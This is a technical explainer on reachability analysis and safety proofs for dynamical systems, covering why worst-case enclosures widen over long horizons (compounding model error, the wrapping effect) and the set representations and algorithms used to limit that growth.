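# Growth of worst-case uncertainty over long planning horizons

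## What a worst-case prediction is and why it widens

A worst-case prediction describes every state a system could be in at some future time, while an ordinary forecast gives the most likely one. Engineers use worst-case predictions to prove safety. If none of the possible states is dangerous, the system will stay safe for the time the prediction covers. But the set of possible states usually grows as the prediction extends further into the future. Eventually it includes dangerous states and the proof fails, even if the system would have stayed safe for years.

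The study of these sets is called reachability analysis. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) traces it to work in the early 1980s on machines with discrete states. Researchers extended it to continuous motion in the 1990s, and engineers now apply it to aircraft, cars, robots, power grids and electronic circuits.

### The terms of a safety proof

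A system's *state* is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as position and speed for a car on a straight road. Its *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state into the next one. Gusts of wind, other drivers and noisy sensors also affect what happens, and the modeller usually knows only how large their effect can get. An unknown input or error that can only be bounded in this way is a *disturbance*. The starting states, the dynamics and the bounds on the disturbances together make up the *world model*, the mathematical description of the environment that a safety claim assumes.

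The *reachable set* at a given time contains all the states the system can be in, over every allowed starting state and disturbance. The *horizon* is how far ahead the prediction reaches, in steps or in seconds. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) describes the usual safety check, which is to compute the states reachable up to the horizon and then check that they all lie in the set of safe states.

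Running many simulations does not answer that question. Chen and Sankaranarayanan, in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulated a small system that switches among four sets of dynamics. Only 6 of 5,000 runs from random starting points entered one particular set. They have also encountered more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random runs missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

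For many classes of system, the reachable set cannot be computed exactly either. The question of whether a state is reachable is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. Chen and Sankaranarayanan cite a proof by Asarin, Maler and Pnueli that this is true with as few as three variables, each changing at a constant rate within a region of the state space, if the rates differ between regions. *On the Decidability of Reachability in Linear Time-Invariant Systems* (Fijalkow, Ouaknine and colleagues, 2018) proves the question undecidable even for linear systems when the allowed inputs form a finite collection of points, lines, planes or their higher-dimensional counterparts. The difficulty comes from the open-ended horizon, since for any fixed number of steps the same question reduces to linear programming, a routine kind of optimisation.

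Practical tools therefore compute an *over-approximation*, or *enclosure*, which is a set guaranteed to contain the reachable set, usually with some excess. If the enclosure contains no unsafe state, neither does the reachable set inside it. A method with this property is *sound*, meaning that whenever it reports safety, every behaviour the world model allows is safe. But an enclosure that overlaps the unsafe states does not prove that the reachable set does too, because the overlap may lie entirely in the excess, and the enclosure alone cannot show whether it does.

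A *vacuous proof* is a correct analysis whose enclosure is too wide to rule out the unsafe states. For example, Chen and Sankaranarayanan enclosed a patient's possible blood glucose levels over 24 hours for two versions of an automatic insulin pump's control algorithm. For one version, the enclosure stayed below 260 mg/dl all day, which proves the bound. For the other, the analysis could not prove it, although the patient's glucose may never exceed 260 mg/dl.

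An enclosure is too wide for a useful proof when its width is large compared with the distance to the nearest unsafe state. For a car, an enclosure 10 m across is good enough on an empty motorway but useless in a traffic queue.

### Three sources of widening

Enclosures widen because the possible futures spread, the model is slightly wrong at every step, and the computation adds states that the system could never reach.

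The position of another car on the road is an example of real spread. Suppose the car's present position and speed are known exactly, but its acceleration can take any value up to 5 m/s² in either direction. After time t, a constant acceleration *a* shifts the car by ½·*a*·t² from where it would have been at constant speed. Its position is therefore uncertain by 2.5 m in each direction after 1 s, 10 m after 2 s and 40 m after 4 s, so doubling the horizon quadruples the uncertainty. A better algorithm cannot remove any of this uncertainty, because the driver may brake or speed up and a sound prediction has to cover both.

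Real bounds can be wider still. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) allows the other driver an acceleration of 9 m/s² in each direction, based on the physical limits of the car. By the same formula, that comes to 72 m after 4 s. The method then narrows the prediction by removing movements that break a traffic rule, such as a no-passing sign, so the guarantee depends on the other driver obeying the sign. Carrizosa-Rendon, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-Aware Online Prediction of Obstacle Occupancy using Zonotopes*, argue that covering every possible manoeuvre tends to be overly conservative and leaves the planner little room. They estimate the other driver's likely actions from the last five observations, taken 0.2 s apart. A driver who brakes hard after a second of steady cruising could fall outside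 such an estimate, so they enlarge the predicted area by a margin. Both methods narrow the prediction by assuming more about the driver, and their guarantees hold only if those assumptions do.

Model error compounds when a long prediction applies the same one-step model many times, because after the first step the model starts from its own slightly wrong output instead of the real state. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) call this the compounding error phenomenon in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. It affects hand-written equations as well as models learned from data. A sound proof has to treat the model's error as another disturbance and widen the set at every step to cover it.

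The third source is the arithmetic itself. Suppose a quantity x loses half its value at each step, so the new x is x − x/2. If x starts between −1 and 1, it lies between −0.5 and 0.5 one step later. Interval arithmetic, a standard technique that replaces each number with a range, treats x and x/2 as if they could vary independently. It subtracts the range from −0.5 to 0.5 from the range from −1 to 1 and gets −1.5 to 1.5. After ten steps, the real range has shrunk to about a thousandth of its original width, while the computed range has grown nearly 58-fold. Writing the rule as x/2 removes all of this excess. Similar growth, known as the wrapping effect, occurs when a program re-encloses the set of possible values in a simple shape at every step.

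### How errors compound from step to step

A formula shows how fast these additions build up. Suppose a model predicts one step ahead from any state with an error of at most ε. Let e(k) be the largest possible distance between the predicted and real states after k steps, and let L be the *Lipschitz constant* of the dynamics, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states.

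The error after the next step has two parts. The model starts from a state that is off by up to e(k), and even perfect dynamics would carry that old error forward, multiplied by at most L. The model's own imperfection then adds up to ε. The total cannot exceed the sum of the two, because the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour through a third. In the worst case, then:

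e(k+1) = L·e(k) + ε

Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, derive the bound in this way for the models that AI agents use to foresee the results of their actions. With no error at the start, the first three values are ε, then Lε + ε, then L²ε + Lε + ε. This is a geometric series, and its sum is:

- e(k) = ε·(Lᵏ − 1)/(L − 1) when L is not 1
- e(k) = k·ε when L = 1

When L is below 1, old errors shrink as new ones are added, and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L), however long the prediction runs. When L is 1, errors simply add up. When L is above 1, they grow exponentially, which Li and colleagues say is the norm for chaotic systems and for robots that push and grip objects.

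*SJEPA* (2026), a paper on learned dynamics, also includes an error e(0) in the starting state, which adds a term Lᵏ·e(0). In an expansive system, even a perfect model's predictions therefore become inaccurate if the first measurement is slightly off. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) lets the one-step error vary between steps, and each later step multiplies an earlier error by L. At L = 1.1, an error made in the first of 25 steps ends up almost ten times as large, while one made in the last step doesn't grow.

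Suppose the nearest unsafe state is a distance of 1 from the predicted path, ε is 0.01, and the starting state is known exactly. At L = 1, this margin lasts 100 steps. At L = 1.1, it lasts 25, and by step 100 the error bound has passed 1,300. At L = 0.9, the error stays below 0.1 and never uses up the margin. The table gives the same count for better models.

| One-step error ε | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
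|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | no limit | 100 steps | 25 steps |
| 0.005 | no limit | 200 steps | 31 steps |
| 0.001 | no limit | 1,000 steps | 48 steps |
| 0.0001 | no limit | 10,000 steps | 72 steps |

At L = 1, a model twice as accurate reaches twice as far. At L = 1.1, halving the error buys only 6 more steps, and a tenfold improvement takes the horizon from 25 steps to 48. The reason is visible if one solves the formula for the number of steps. With a margin M, the horizon is

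k = ln(1 + M·(L − 1)/ε) / ln L

and ε appears only inside the logarithm. Each further tenfold gain in accuracy adds about 24 steps, the same amount every time, though each such gain is likely to be harder to get than the one before. So for expansive systems the horizon grows only with the logarithm of accuracy. Weather forecasters live with much the same arithmetic: skilful forecasts of day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes reach about ten days, and a tenfold cut in the error of the starting conditions would add up to five.

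Lowering L from 1.1 to 1.05, with ε back at 0.01, extends the horizon from 25 steps to 36, nearly twice the gain from halving the error.

A badly chosen L can also make the bound show growth that the system does not have. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, point out that for a system in continuous time, the Lipschitz constant of the velocity rule cannot distinguish contraction from expansion. For example, if a state decays towards zero at a rate equal to its own size, the distance between two such states shrinks to 37 per cent of its initial value in one unit of time, yet a bound built on that constant lets it grow 2.7-fold. Liu and colleagues instead use a one-sided constant μ, which is negative when trajectories draw together.

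A worst-case prediction assumes that the error at every step points in the worst direction. A probabilistic bound doesn't assume this. It gives a set that contains the state with, say, 99.9 per cent probability, and this set can be far narrower. If the errors of 0.01 at L = 1 were independent and equally likely to point either way, the typical error after 100 steps would be 0.1 instead of 1. But errors don't cancel this way if they are systematic or caused by an opponent looking for a weak spot. When the set is estimated from sampled simulations, Liu and colleagues observe that a bound on the probability of the missed states doesn't limit how far away those states are. A rarely visited region can therefore extend well beyond the estimate and break a safety limit.

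A stricter requirement is that every reachable state lie close to the set estimated from the samples. Liu and colleagues show that, for any method that uses only the endpoints of independent runs, the number of simulations needed to meet this requirement grows in the worst case as e to the power n·μ·T, where n is the number of state variables and T is the horizon. With four variables and μ = 0.1 per second, every extra ten seconds of horizon multiplies the required number by about 55.

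## How re-enclosing a set at every step inflates it

An enclosure can grow exponentially even when the model is perfect, no disturbance acts and the reachable set never changes size. A simple shape such as a box rarely fits the set exactly, so each re-enclosure adds some states that the system can't reach, and the next step carries them forward along with the real ones. This is how the wrapping effect arises. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005), in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs*, credit the mathematician Ramon Moore with first observing it in 1965. (An ODE, or ordinary differential equation, is a rule for how fast a state changes.)

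### Moore's rotating box

Moore's classic example has two state variables, x and y, which change at the rates

x′ = y and y′ = −x

Suppose every state circles the origin at the same constant angular speed, and the starting state lies in an upright square with sides of 0.1. The square turns as it travels around the origin, but it keeps its size and shape.

A program that stores one range for x and another for y can only represent upright boxes. After each step it has to replace the tilted square with the smallest upright box around it. A square turned by an angle θ needs a box wider by the factor

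|cos θ| + |sin θ|

Enclosing a square rotated by 45° in an upright box multiplies the width by √2, about 1.41. The next step rotates this larger box by another 45° and encloses it again, which multiplies the width by another √2. After eight steps the real square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide.

Shorter time steps usually make a simulation more accurate. Here they can make the enclosure much worse.

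| Steps per revolution | Turn per step | Growth in width after one revolution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | none |
| 8 | 45° | 16-fold |
| 16 | 22.5° | 72-fold |
| 36 | 10° | 199-fold |
| 360 | 1° | 480-fold |

Quarter turns don't widen the box because they turn an upright box into another upright box. For a small angle θ, the widening factor cos θ + sin θ is close to 1 + θ, and with n steps per revolution, θ is 2π/n. The product of n such factors tends to e^(2π), about 535, as n grows. Ten revolutions in very short steps therefore widen the box by a factor of about 10²⁷.

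A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. By the error formula for L = 1, the errors of successive steps should only add up, so all of the exponential growth comes from re-enclosing the set in a box at every step.

### The dependency problem

The growth in the earlier example of x − x/2 had a different cause, the *dependency problem*, which arises when a variable occurs more than once in a formula. Neher and colleagues illustrate it with x/(1 + x), where x lies between 1 and 2. The true range is 1/2 to 2/3. Interval arithmetic divides the range from 1 to 2 by the range from 2 to 3 and gets 1/3 to 1, which is four times as wide as the true range. Rewriting the function as 1 − 1/(1 + x), where x occurs only once, gives the exact range.

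Rewriting the formula for one step doesn't help with the rotating box. After a turn of 45°, the new coordinates are (x + y)/√2 and (y − x)/√2. Each variable occurs once in each formula, so interval arithmetic computes both ranges exactly. The new box is still too large because it includes impossible combinations, such as the corner where both coordinates are at their maximum.

Neumaier (2002), in *Taylor forms*, defines dependence more broadly, so that wrapping is a special case that arises in long chains of operations. This makes sense because if a program first combined the eight rotations into a single formula, they would cancel out and the program would return the original box with no excess.

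### Why boxes grow faster than real errors

In a linear system without disturbances, one step multiplies the state by a matrix T, a table of fixed coefficients. Let r be the list of half-widths of the current box. To cover the worst case, the program has to let every coefficient push in the same direction, so it ignores their signs. The new half-widths are |T|·r, where |T| is the matrix T with every entry replaced by its absolute value. After k steps:

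- the computed box has half-widths |T|ᵏ·r
- the smallest upright box around the real set has half-widths |Tᵏ|·r

The real set evolves with the powers of T, but the computed box evolves with the powers of |T|, in which positive and negative terms can no longer cancel. For the 45° rotation, T⁸ returns every state to where it started, while |T|⁸ multiplies the width of a square by 16.

The long-run rate of growth depends on the *eigenvalues* of the matrix. In the simplest case, an eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along one direction. The *spectral radius* is the largest absolute value of the eigenvalues. For a rotation T by an angle θ of up to 90°, Neumaier calculates that |T| has a spectral radius of cos θ + sin θ, although T has a spectral radius of 1. Rounding errors are enough to start the growth. At 45°, where the growth factor is √2 per step, an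 error of 10⁻¹⁶ passes 1 after 107 steps, or about 13 revolutions.

Wrapping can be harder to notice when the real errors also grow. Neumaier studies a system near an unstable equilibrium, where T has the rows (6.2, −3.8) and (6.3, −3.7). Its eigenvalues are 2 and 0.5, so real errors roughly double at each step. But |T| has a spectral radius of 10, so an error in the enclosure grows about tenfold per step, from 10⁻¹⁵ to about 1 within some 15 steps. A real starting state that is off by at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ is still less than 0.002 from the equilibrium after 35 steps.

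In *A New Perspective on the Wrapping Effect in Interval Methods*, Nedialkov and Jackson (2001) treat wrapping as a form of numerical instability and analyze it using eigenvalues rather than complicated geometric arguments.

Using a different fixed shape doesn't solve the problem in general. Kühn (1998), in *Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect*, makes the same argument for the balls of any norm, meaning any way of measuring length. Discs would work in Moore's example, since a rotated disc is still a disc. But if the system stretches a disc to twice its length in one direction and then squeezes it back, a program that re-encloses it in a disc after each step ends up with a disc twice as wide as the original.

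### Boxes that turn with the set

Validated integration is the branch of numerical analysis that computes guaranteed bounds on the solutions of differential equations. Moore's original *direct method* takes two stages for each time step:

1. Find a rough box that certainly contains every trajectory during the whole step.
2. Expand the solution as a Taylor series, a polynomial in the length of the step. Evaluate the polynomial on the current box, bound the neglected terms using the rough box, and add the two results.

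For a linear system, the second stage turns the current box u into T·u + z, where z is a small box that covers the neglected terms. The result is an upright box, so the method has the full wrapping effect.

The *parallelepiped method* instead stores a slanted box as a centre, a matrix A whose columns are the edge directions, and a list r of ranges along those edges. At each step it multiplies the centre and A by T, which moves the whole slanted box exactly. It wraps only the small box z, which it converts into the slanted coordinates with the inverse of A and adds to r. In Moore's example the edges turn with the square, so almost all of the growth disappears.

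But this works well only if all eigenvalues of T are the same size. Otherwise the edges all turn towards the direction that shrinks least, until they are nearly parallel. Nearly parallel edges reach only a short distance sideways, so the program has to lengthen them greatly to cover even a tiny sideways error. If lengths halve at each step in one direction and stay constant in another, the lengthening needed can double at each step. At that rate, a rounding error of 10⁻¹⁶ grows to about 1 after 53 steps. Neher and colleagues say the method usually breaks down.

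Rudolf Lohner's *QR method*, from the 1980s, keeps the edges at right angles by enclosing the slanted box that T produces in a rectangular one, turned so that the longest edges of the two boxes line up. The name comes from a standard way of splitting a matrix into Q, whose columns are at right angles, and R, which has only zeros below its diagonal. The program uses the columns of Q as the new edge directions and applies R to the widths.

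This still wraps the whole set at every step, but it usually does little harm. The eigenvalues of a triangular matrix such as R are its diagonal entries, so ignoring the signs of the entries doesn't change the sizes of the eigenvalues. When T is the same at every step, this largely removes the inflation that the difference between T and |T| causes in upright boxes.

Neher and colleagues tested these methods on three linear systems with three variables each, starting from ranges 0.002 wide. One system contracts, one rotates and one does both. The table gives the width of the first variable's range at time 100, or the earlier time at which the program stopped.

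| Method | Contraction | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.0017 | stopped at 76.5 | stopped at 85.5 |
| Parallelepiped | stopped at 52.6 | 0.0030 | stopped at 75.2 |
| QR | 0.0017 | 0.0030 | 0.0027 |

Only the QR method handled all three. Zhang and Yap (2025), in *A Novel Approach to the Initial Value Problem with a Complete Validated Algorithm*, write that experts still regard it as the best technique against wrapping.

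The QR method can also fail, as Kühn showed with a cycle of six simple maps. The cycle shears the plane along the x-axis, undoes the shear, doubles all lengths along the x-axis, shears along the y-axis, undoes that shear, and halves the lengths along the x-axis. Every state is then back where it began, but the QR enclosure is twice as wide. After 1,000 steps, the enclosure is about 10⁵⁰ times too wide. Kühn's remedy uses zonotopes, which are sets built by adding line segments, and keeps the excess growing more slowly than exponentially. The way a program simplifies the zonotopes still matters, because repeatedly enclosing parts of a zonotope in boxes causes wrapping again, as *RAZeR* (2026) notes.

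### Taylor models for curved sets

All of these boxes are convex, meaning they contain the straight line between any two of their points. Nonlinear dynamics can bend a set into a crescent, and a convex enclosure of the crescent must also cover its hollow. A *Taylor model*, which Martin Berz's group popularised in the 1990s, can represent the curved shape. It describes the current state by a polynomial in the unknown starting values, plus a small interval that covers whatever the polynomial leaves out.

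Neher and colleagues demonstrate this on a system with two variables, u and v, and the rates

u′ = v and v′ = u²

At the start, u lies between 0.95 and 1.05 and v lies between −1.05 and −0.95. They write these values as u = 1 + a and v = −1 + b, where a and b are unknown numbers between −0.05 and 0.05. The program substitutes a guess for the solution into the right-hand sides, integrates over time to get a better guess, and repeats. After three rounds, the Taylor model at time 0.1 is

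- u = 0.904667 + 1.01a + 0.1b, plus an interval from −0.00005 to 0.00008
- v = −0.909333 + 0.19a + 1.01b + 0.1a², plus an interval from −0.00018 to 0.00016

The polynomial for u spans a range 0.111 wide, while the interval is 0.00013 wide, so nearly all of the uncertainty is in symbols that the program can carry forward exactly. The a² term curves the set, and because a and b mean the same thing in both lines, the model also records how u and v vary together, which an upright box can't do.

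The next step starts from these formulas, and by time 0.2 the interval for u has roughly doubled, to 0.00028. In this simple version of the method, the intervals never get narrower and often grow exponentially, because the program still handles them as upright boxes. Neumaier therefore rejects Berz's claim that Taylor models practically eliminate the wrapping effect. Taylor models reduce the part that comes from curvature, but the error interval is still subject to wrapping, like any other box. In the three linear tests of Neher and colleagues, the simple version returned ranges between 10²² and 10⁴⁵ wide.

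Berz and Kyoko Makino developed two techniques for controlling the interval. The first, *shrink wrapping*, enlarges the polynomial slightly until it covers the interval as well, then sets the interval to zero. Neher and colleagues give an example in which one variable is 2 + 4a + ½a², plus an interval from −0.2 to 0.2, with a between −1 and 1. Multiplying the coefficients of a and a² by 1.1125 makes the interval unnecessary. The enlarged set is described entirely by symbols, so the next step can carry it forward without boxing it.

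For a linear system, shrink wrapping amounts to the parallelepiped method and fails in the same cases. It matched the QR result on the rotating system, but on the contracting system it returned a range about 10¹¹¹ wide.

*Preconditioning* deals with this by splitting the description into two Taylor models. The inner model maps the starting values to intermediate variables, and the outer model maps those to the current state. Neher and colleagues prove that moving forward in time changes only the outer model. The program can therefore choose a well-behaved outer model at each step, such as one with the right-angled edges used in the QR method, and move everything else into the inner model. With preconditioning, Taylor models gave the same ranges as the QR method on all three linear systems.

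Their advantage appears on nonlinear problems. Neher and colleagues ran the u and v system in Lohner's program, AWA, and in Berz and Makino's program, COSY Infinity, using QR-based techniques in both. The enclosures were similar in quality at first. AWA's began to grow very rapidly near time 2.8, and the program stopped at 3.75, while COSY Infinity was still producing useful enclosures at time 6.

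The drawback is that polynomials in many variables take a lot of computing time. Neumaier describes a comparison of COSY Infinity and AWA on an asteroid's orbit, for which Makino had tuned both programs. COSY Infinity used about 60 times as much processor time as AWA, but its excess per revolution was about 1,000 times smaller.

### The wrapping-free method for linear systems

For linear systems there is a way to avoid the problem altogether, even with disturbances. Suppose each step multiplies the state by a matrix Φ and then adds a disturbance from a known set U. If Ωₙ is the reachable set after n steps, then

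Ωₙ₊₁ = ΦΩₙ ⊕ U

where ⊕ stands for the *Minkowski sum*, the set of all results of adding a point of one set to a point of the other. Repeated sums make the exact set more and more complicated. If a program simplifies it after every step, the next multiplication by Φ also acts on the excess, and the error can grow exponentially.

Le Guernic, Girard and Maler (2006), in *Efficient Computation of Reachable Sets of Linear Time-Invariant Systems with Inputs*, separate the multiplication from the sum. Written out in full, the reachable set is

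Ωₙ = ΦⁿΩ₀ ⊕ U ⊕ ΦU ⊕ … ⊕ Φⁿ⁻¹U

They compute it with three sequences of sets:

- Xₙ = ΦXₙ₋₁, starting from X₀ = Ω₀, follows the initial set.
- Vₙ = ΦVₙ₋₁, starting from V₀ = U, follows the effect of a single disturbance.
- Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ ⊕ Vₙ₋₁, starting from zero, adds up these effects.

The reachable set is then Xₙ ⊕ Sₙ. Each step multiplies only X and V by Φ, and these never become more complicated than the initial set and U. The complicated set S only gains new pieces, so a program can replace each piece with its box before adding it, and no later step will turn or stretch that box. Because the sum of the boxes around two sets is exactly the box around their sum, the final result is the smallest upright box around the true reachable set, however many steps the program has taken.

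Suppose a square of half-width 1 turns by 45° per step, and a disturbance of up to 0.01 acts on each variable at every step. After eight steps, re-enclosing the set at every step gives a half-width of 16.36, while the three sequences give 1.10. After 80 steps, the half-widths are about 10¹² and 1.97. The growth from 1 to 1.97 is real, because disturbances can accumulate in this system.

The method also takes little computation. In 2006, Le Guernic and colleagues computed 100 steps of a system with 100 variables in about 8 seconds. Enclosing the pieces in boxes wasn't much faster than the exact calculation, but it reduced memory use from 33.7 MB to under 1 MB.

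### Why nonlinear systems have no equivalent

The method depends on a linear map acting on each part of a sum separately, so that Φ(a + b) = Φa + Φb. Nonlinear maps don't have this property. For example, (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b², and the middle term depends on both a and b. A program therefore can't follow the initial state and the disturbances separately and add them at the end. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) also points out that a linear map turns the convex hull of some points into the convex hull of their images, so following the corners is enough. This fails for nonlinear functions.

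Many programs handle a nonlinear system by replacing it with a linear one for a single step and treating the difference as a disturbance. Wetzlinger, Kulmburg and colleagues describe the procedure in *Adaptive Reachability Algorithms for Nonlinear Systems Using Abstraction Error Analysis*. The program linearises the system near the centre of the current enclosure and guesses a bound on the resulting error. It then computes the error over all the states the enclosure could reach during the step. If the computed error exceeds the guess, the program enlarges the guess and tries again.

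Each step starts from the previous step's enclosure, and the error it adds depends on the size of that enclosure, including any excess. In one of Kühn's examples, the added error grows with the square of the enclosure's radius, so an enclosure twice as wide as necessary adds four times as much error at the next step.

Wetzlinger and colleagues state that no wrapping-free algorithm exists for nonlinear differential equations, which still appears to be true in late 2026. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) says that set propagation suffers from wrapping whatever shape the program uses. *TERA* (2026), a new Taylor-model program, includes Florian Bünger's refined version of shrink wrapping to limit the effect over long horizons.

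*GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control* (2026) uses the same kind of sum as Le Guernic and colleagues. It encloses the reachable set of a nonlinear system in a planned path plus a sum of error sets, one from each step, each multiplied by a matrix. The sum causes no wrapping by itself, but each error set has to cover the linearisation error over all the states the system might occupy, so a wider enclosure still requires larger error sets.

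Polynomial systems that move in discrete steps are the nearest thing to an exception. *Data-Driven Nonconvex Reachability Analysis using Exact Set Propagation* (2026) reports tight enclosures for such a system. But the exact result of applying a quadratic map ten times is generally a polynomial of degree 1,024, and a program that simplifies the polynomial along the way has to enclose the set again.

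## Choosing a set representation and finding the source of the growth

A program that propagates a set has to store it in some finite form, and the choice of form determines which steps of the calculation add excess. Four operations matter most:

- A linear map moves the set forward by one step.
- A Minkowski sum adds the effect of a disturbance.
- An intersection removes states, for example those that a sensor reading rules out.
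- A convex hull joins the sets at two successive times, to help cover the motion in between.

An operation is exact for a type of set if the result is always another set of that type. Otherwise the program has to enclose the result in a larger set of that type, and wrapping can enlarge the excess at later steps.

### What each type of set can represent exactly

The table follows a comparison by Althoff and colleagues. "No" means that the program has to re-enclose the result.

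| Type of set | Linear map | Minkowski sum | Intersection | Convex hull | Storage as steps add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval (box) | no | exact | exact | no | constant |
| Ellipsoid | exact | no | no | no | constant |
| Polytope, stored as faces | exact if the map is invertible | exact, exponential cost | exact | exact, very costly | grows with each sum |
| Polytope, stored as corners | exact | exact, exponential cost | exact, very costly | exact | grows with each sum |
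| Zonotope | exact | exact | no | no | grows by a fixed amount per step |
| Constrained zonotope | exact | exact | exact | exact, but costlier | as for zonotopes, plus constraints |
| Support function | exact | exact | no simple formula | exact | constant for a fixed list of directions |
| Polynomial zonotope | exact | exact | no | exact | grows fastest under nonlinear maps |
| Taylor model | exact only without an error interval | exact | no | exact only without an error interval | constant at a fixed polynomial order |

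Boxes work well for *monotone* systems, in which larger starting values and inputs always lead to larger values later, so two extreme trajectories bound all the others. Ellipsoids need only n(n + 3)/2 numbers for n state variables, or 65 for ten variables. But the sum of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid, so ellipsoids are best for linear systems with little disturbance.

Polytopes, which are shapes with flat faces, describe unsafe regions well, but propagating them is practical only with a few variables. A polytope can be stored as a list of faces or a list of corners, and these lists can differ greatly in length. A box in 20 dimensions has 40 faces and about a million corners, so an operation that is easy in one form can be impractical in the other.

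A zonotope consists of a centre c and a list of line segments, called *generators*. It contains all the points

c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … + αₚgₚ

where each α lies between −1 and 1. To apply a linear map, the program multiplies the centre and every generator by the matrix. To add another zonotope, it adds the two centres and joins the two lists. Both operations remain cheap with hundreds of variables, which makes zonotopes a standard choice for linear systems and for mildly nonlinear ones.

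Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so cutting off one side usually leaves a shape that is not a zonotope. A constrained zonotope can represent any polytope because it adds linear equations that the α values must satisfy. It suits problems in which measurements or switching conditions repeatedly cut the set.

A support function describes a convex set by how far it extends in each direction. In direction d, its value is the maximum of d·x over all points x in the set. Adding two sets adds their values in each direction. A program usually evaluates the function only in a fixed list of directions, which gives a polytope that encloses the set. This is efficient for large linear systems when the safety requirement concerns only a few quantities, such as the temperature at one point of a heated block.

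Strongly nonlinear systems need sets that can be curved. A polynomial zonotope allows powers and products of the α values, so it can represent shapes such as the arc of points (α, α²). It can take a lot of storage, since squaring a set with 100 terms can produce about 5,000 products. A Taylor model can represent the same curved shapes, but it keeps only the polynomial terms up to a fixed order and bounds the rest with an error interval. With ten unknowns and order four, it has at most 1,001 coefficients per state variable.

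### How order reduction brings wrapping back

Zonotopes handle both operations of a linear step exactly, but their lists of generators keep growing. If a system has six state variables and a separate disturbance acts on each, every step adds six generators. After 1,000 steps, the program has to multiply more than 6,000 generators by the next map. Total memory and computing time grow with the square of the number of steps.

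Programs therefore limit the *order* of a zonotope, which is the number of generators divided by the number of state variables. With six variables, a limit of 20 allows 120 generators. Each step then works as follows:

1. The program multiplies the centre and all the generators by the map.
2. It adds new generators for the disturbance and, in a nonlinear system, for the linearisation error.
3. If the list is now too long, the program picks out surplus generators and replaces them with a box, which needs only one generator per variable.
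4. The next map turns and stretches the box. When a later reduction encloses its edges in another upright box, the excess grows again, as in Moore's example.

A common method, due to Antoine Girard, puts a box around the generators that are shortest or closest to an axis, because a box fits these best. For example, if the surplus generators are (0.3, 0.1), (0.1, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.1), the box around them has half-widths of 0.5 and 0.4, the sums of the absolute values in each coordinate. The box has an area of 0.80, while the set the three generators span has an area of 0.48.

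Halving the time step roughly halves the error bound for a linear system when no reduction is used. Shorter steps mean more reductions when it is used, and Althoff and colleagues point out that the error may then no longer shrink. The wrapping-free method avoids this for linear systems, so reduction matters most for nonlinear ones.

*Absorption* is another way to remove generators, besides boxing. It chooses one generator per variable as a basis and lengthens these until they cover the surplus generators. It adds no excess if each surplus generator is parallel to one in the basis. But like the parallelepiped method, it works badly when the basis generators are nearly parallel to each other.

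*RAZeR*, a method from November 2026, chooses between boxing and absorption separately for each surplus generator. It uses the next step's map to estimate how large the set would be after that step under each option, and picks the option with the smaller estimate.

Suppose the next map is a rotation by 45° and the surplus generator is (0.1, 0.1). The rotation aligns this generator with an axis, so it has a half-width of 0.14 in one coordinate and zero in the other. If the program encloses the generator in a box before rotating, the rotated box has a half-width of 0.14 in both coordinates, which doubles the total. If the basis already contains a generator in the same direction, absorbing the surplus generator into it avoids the extra width. The enclosure remains sound whichever option the program picks, so a poor estimate only makes it less accurate.

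The test covered 11 nonlinear scenarios at orders 3, 5, 10 and 20, for 44 runs per method. *RAZeR* completed all 44. Girard's method completed 43, and another boxing method, by Christophe Combastel, completed 39. A method that aligns the box with the main directions of the surplus completed 18, and pure absorption completed 9. In the failed runs, the set exploded in size. *RAZeR* took about 10 per cent longer on average than the best competing method, and matched or beat the best of the four in 82 per cent of cases.

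It did worse on a chemical reaction called Robertson's system and on a jet engine model. At order 3, its enclosure for the chemical reaction was 7.5 times as large as Combastel's. The paper attributes this to inaccurate predictions of the next map. Its data support this, because a variant with a fixed threshold of 0.1 instead of a prediction gave an enclosure one-sixteenth the size on the same run.

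### Tests that locate the source of the growth

One can find out why an enclosure is wide by comparing it with states the system can certainly reach, then changing one part of the calculation at a time.

An *inner approximation* is a set that lies inside the reachable set. The true boundary lies between the inner approximation and the enclosure, so the enclosure's excess can be no larger than the gap between them. Simulations give a rougher version of the same check. Apart from small numerical errors, every simulated state is reachable, so the true range of a variable is at least as wide as the simulated one.

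The following procedure separates the main causes:

1. Plot the width of each variable's range against time on a logarithmic scale. Steady exponential growth appears as a straight rising line. If the line curves upwards, the linearisation error is probably growing with the enclosure.
2. Simulate the system from the corners of the starting set, with disturbances at their extremes, and plot the spread on the same axes. If it grows with the enclosure, much of the growth is real, and a better set representation won't remove it.
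3. If the simulations stay close together while the enclosure grows, compute an inner approximation where a method exists. Simulations can miss rare extremes, so a gap between them and the enclosure suggests excess but doesn't prove it.
4. Halve the time step. If the enclosure narrows, errors in approximating the motion within each step were too large. If it widens, the program is probably losing accuracy each time it re-encloses the set.
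5. Raise the zonotope order, or the polynomial order of a Taylor model. If the enclosure narrows, the program was discarding too much detail.
6. Halve the starting set. If the enclosure shrinks to much less than half its width and the simulated spread doesn't, the dynamics are too curved for the set representation. Splitting the starting set or using a nonconvex set should help.
7. Set the assumed model error to zero, and then the disturbance. The resulting enclosures are useless as proofs, but the fall in width shows how much each assumption contributes.

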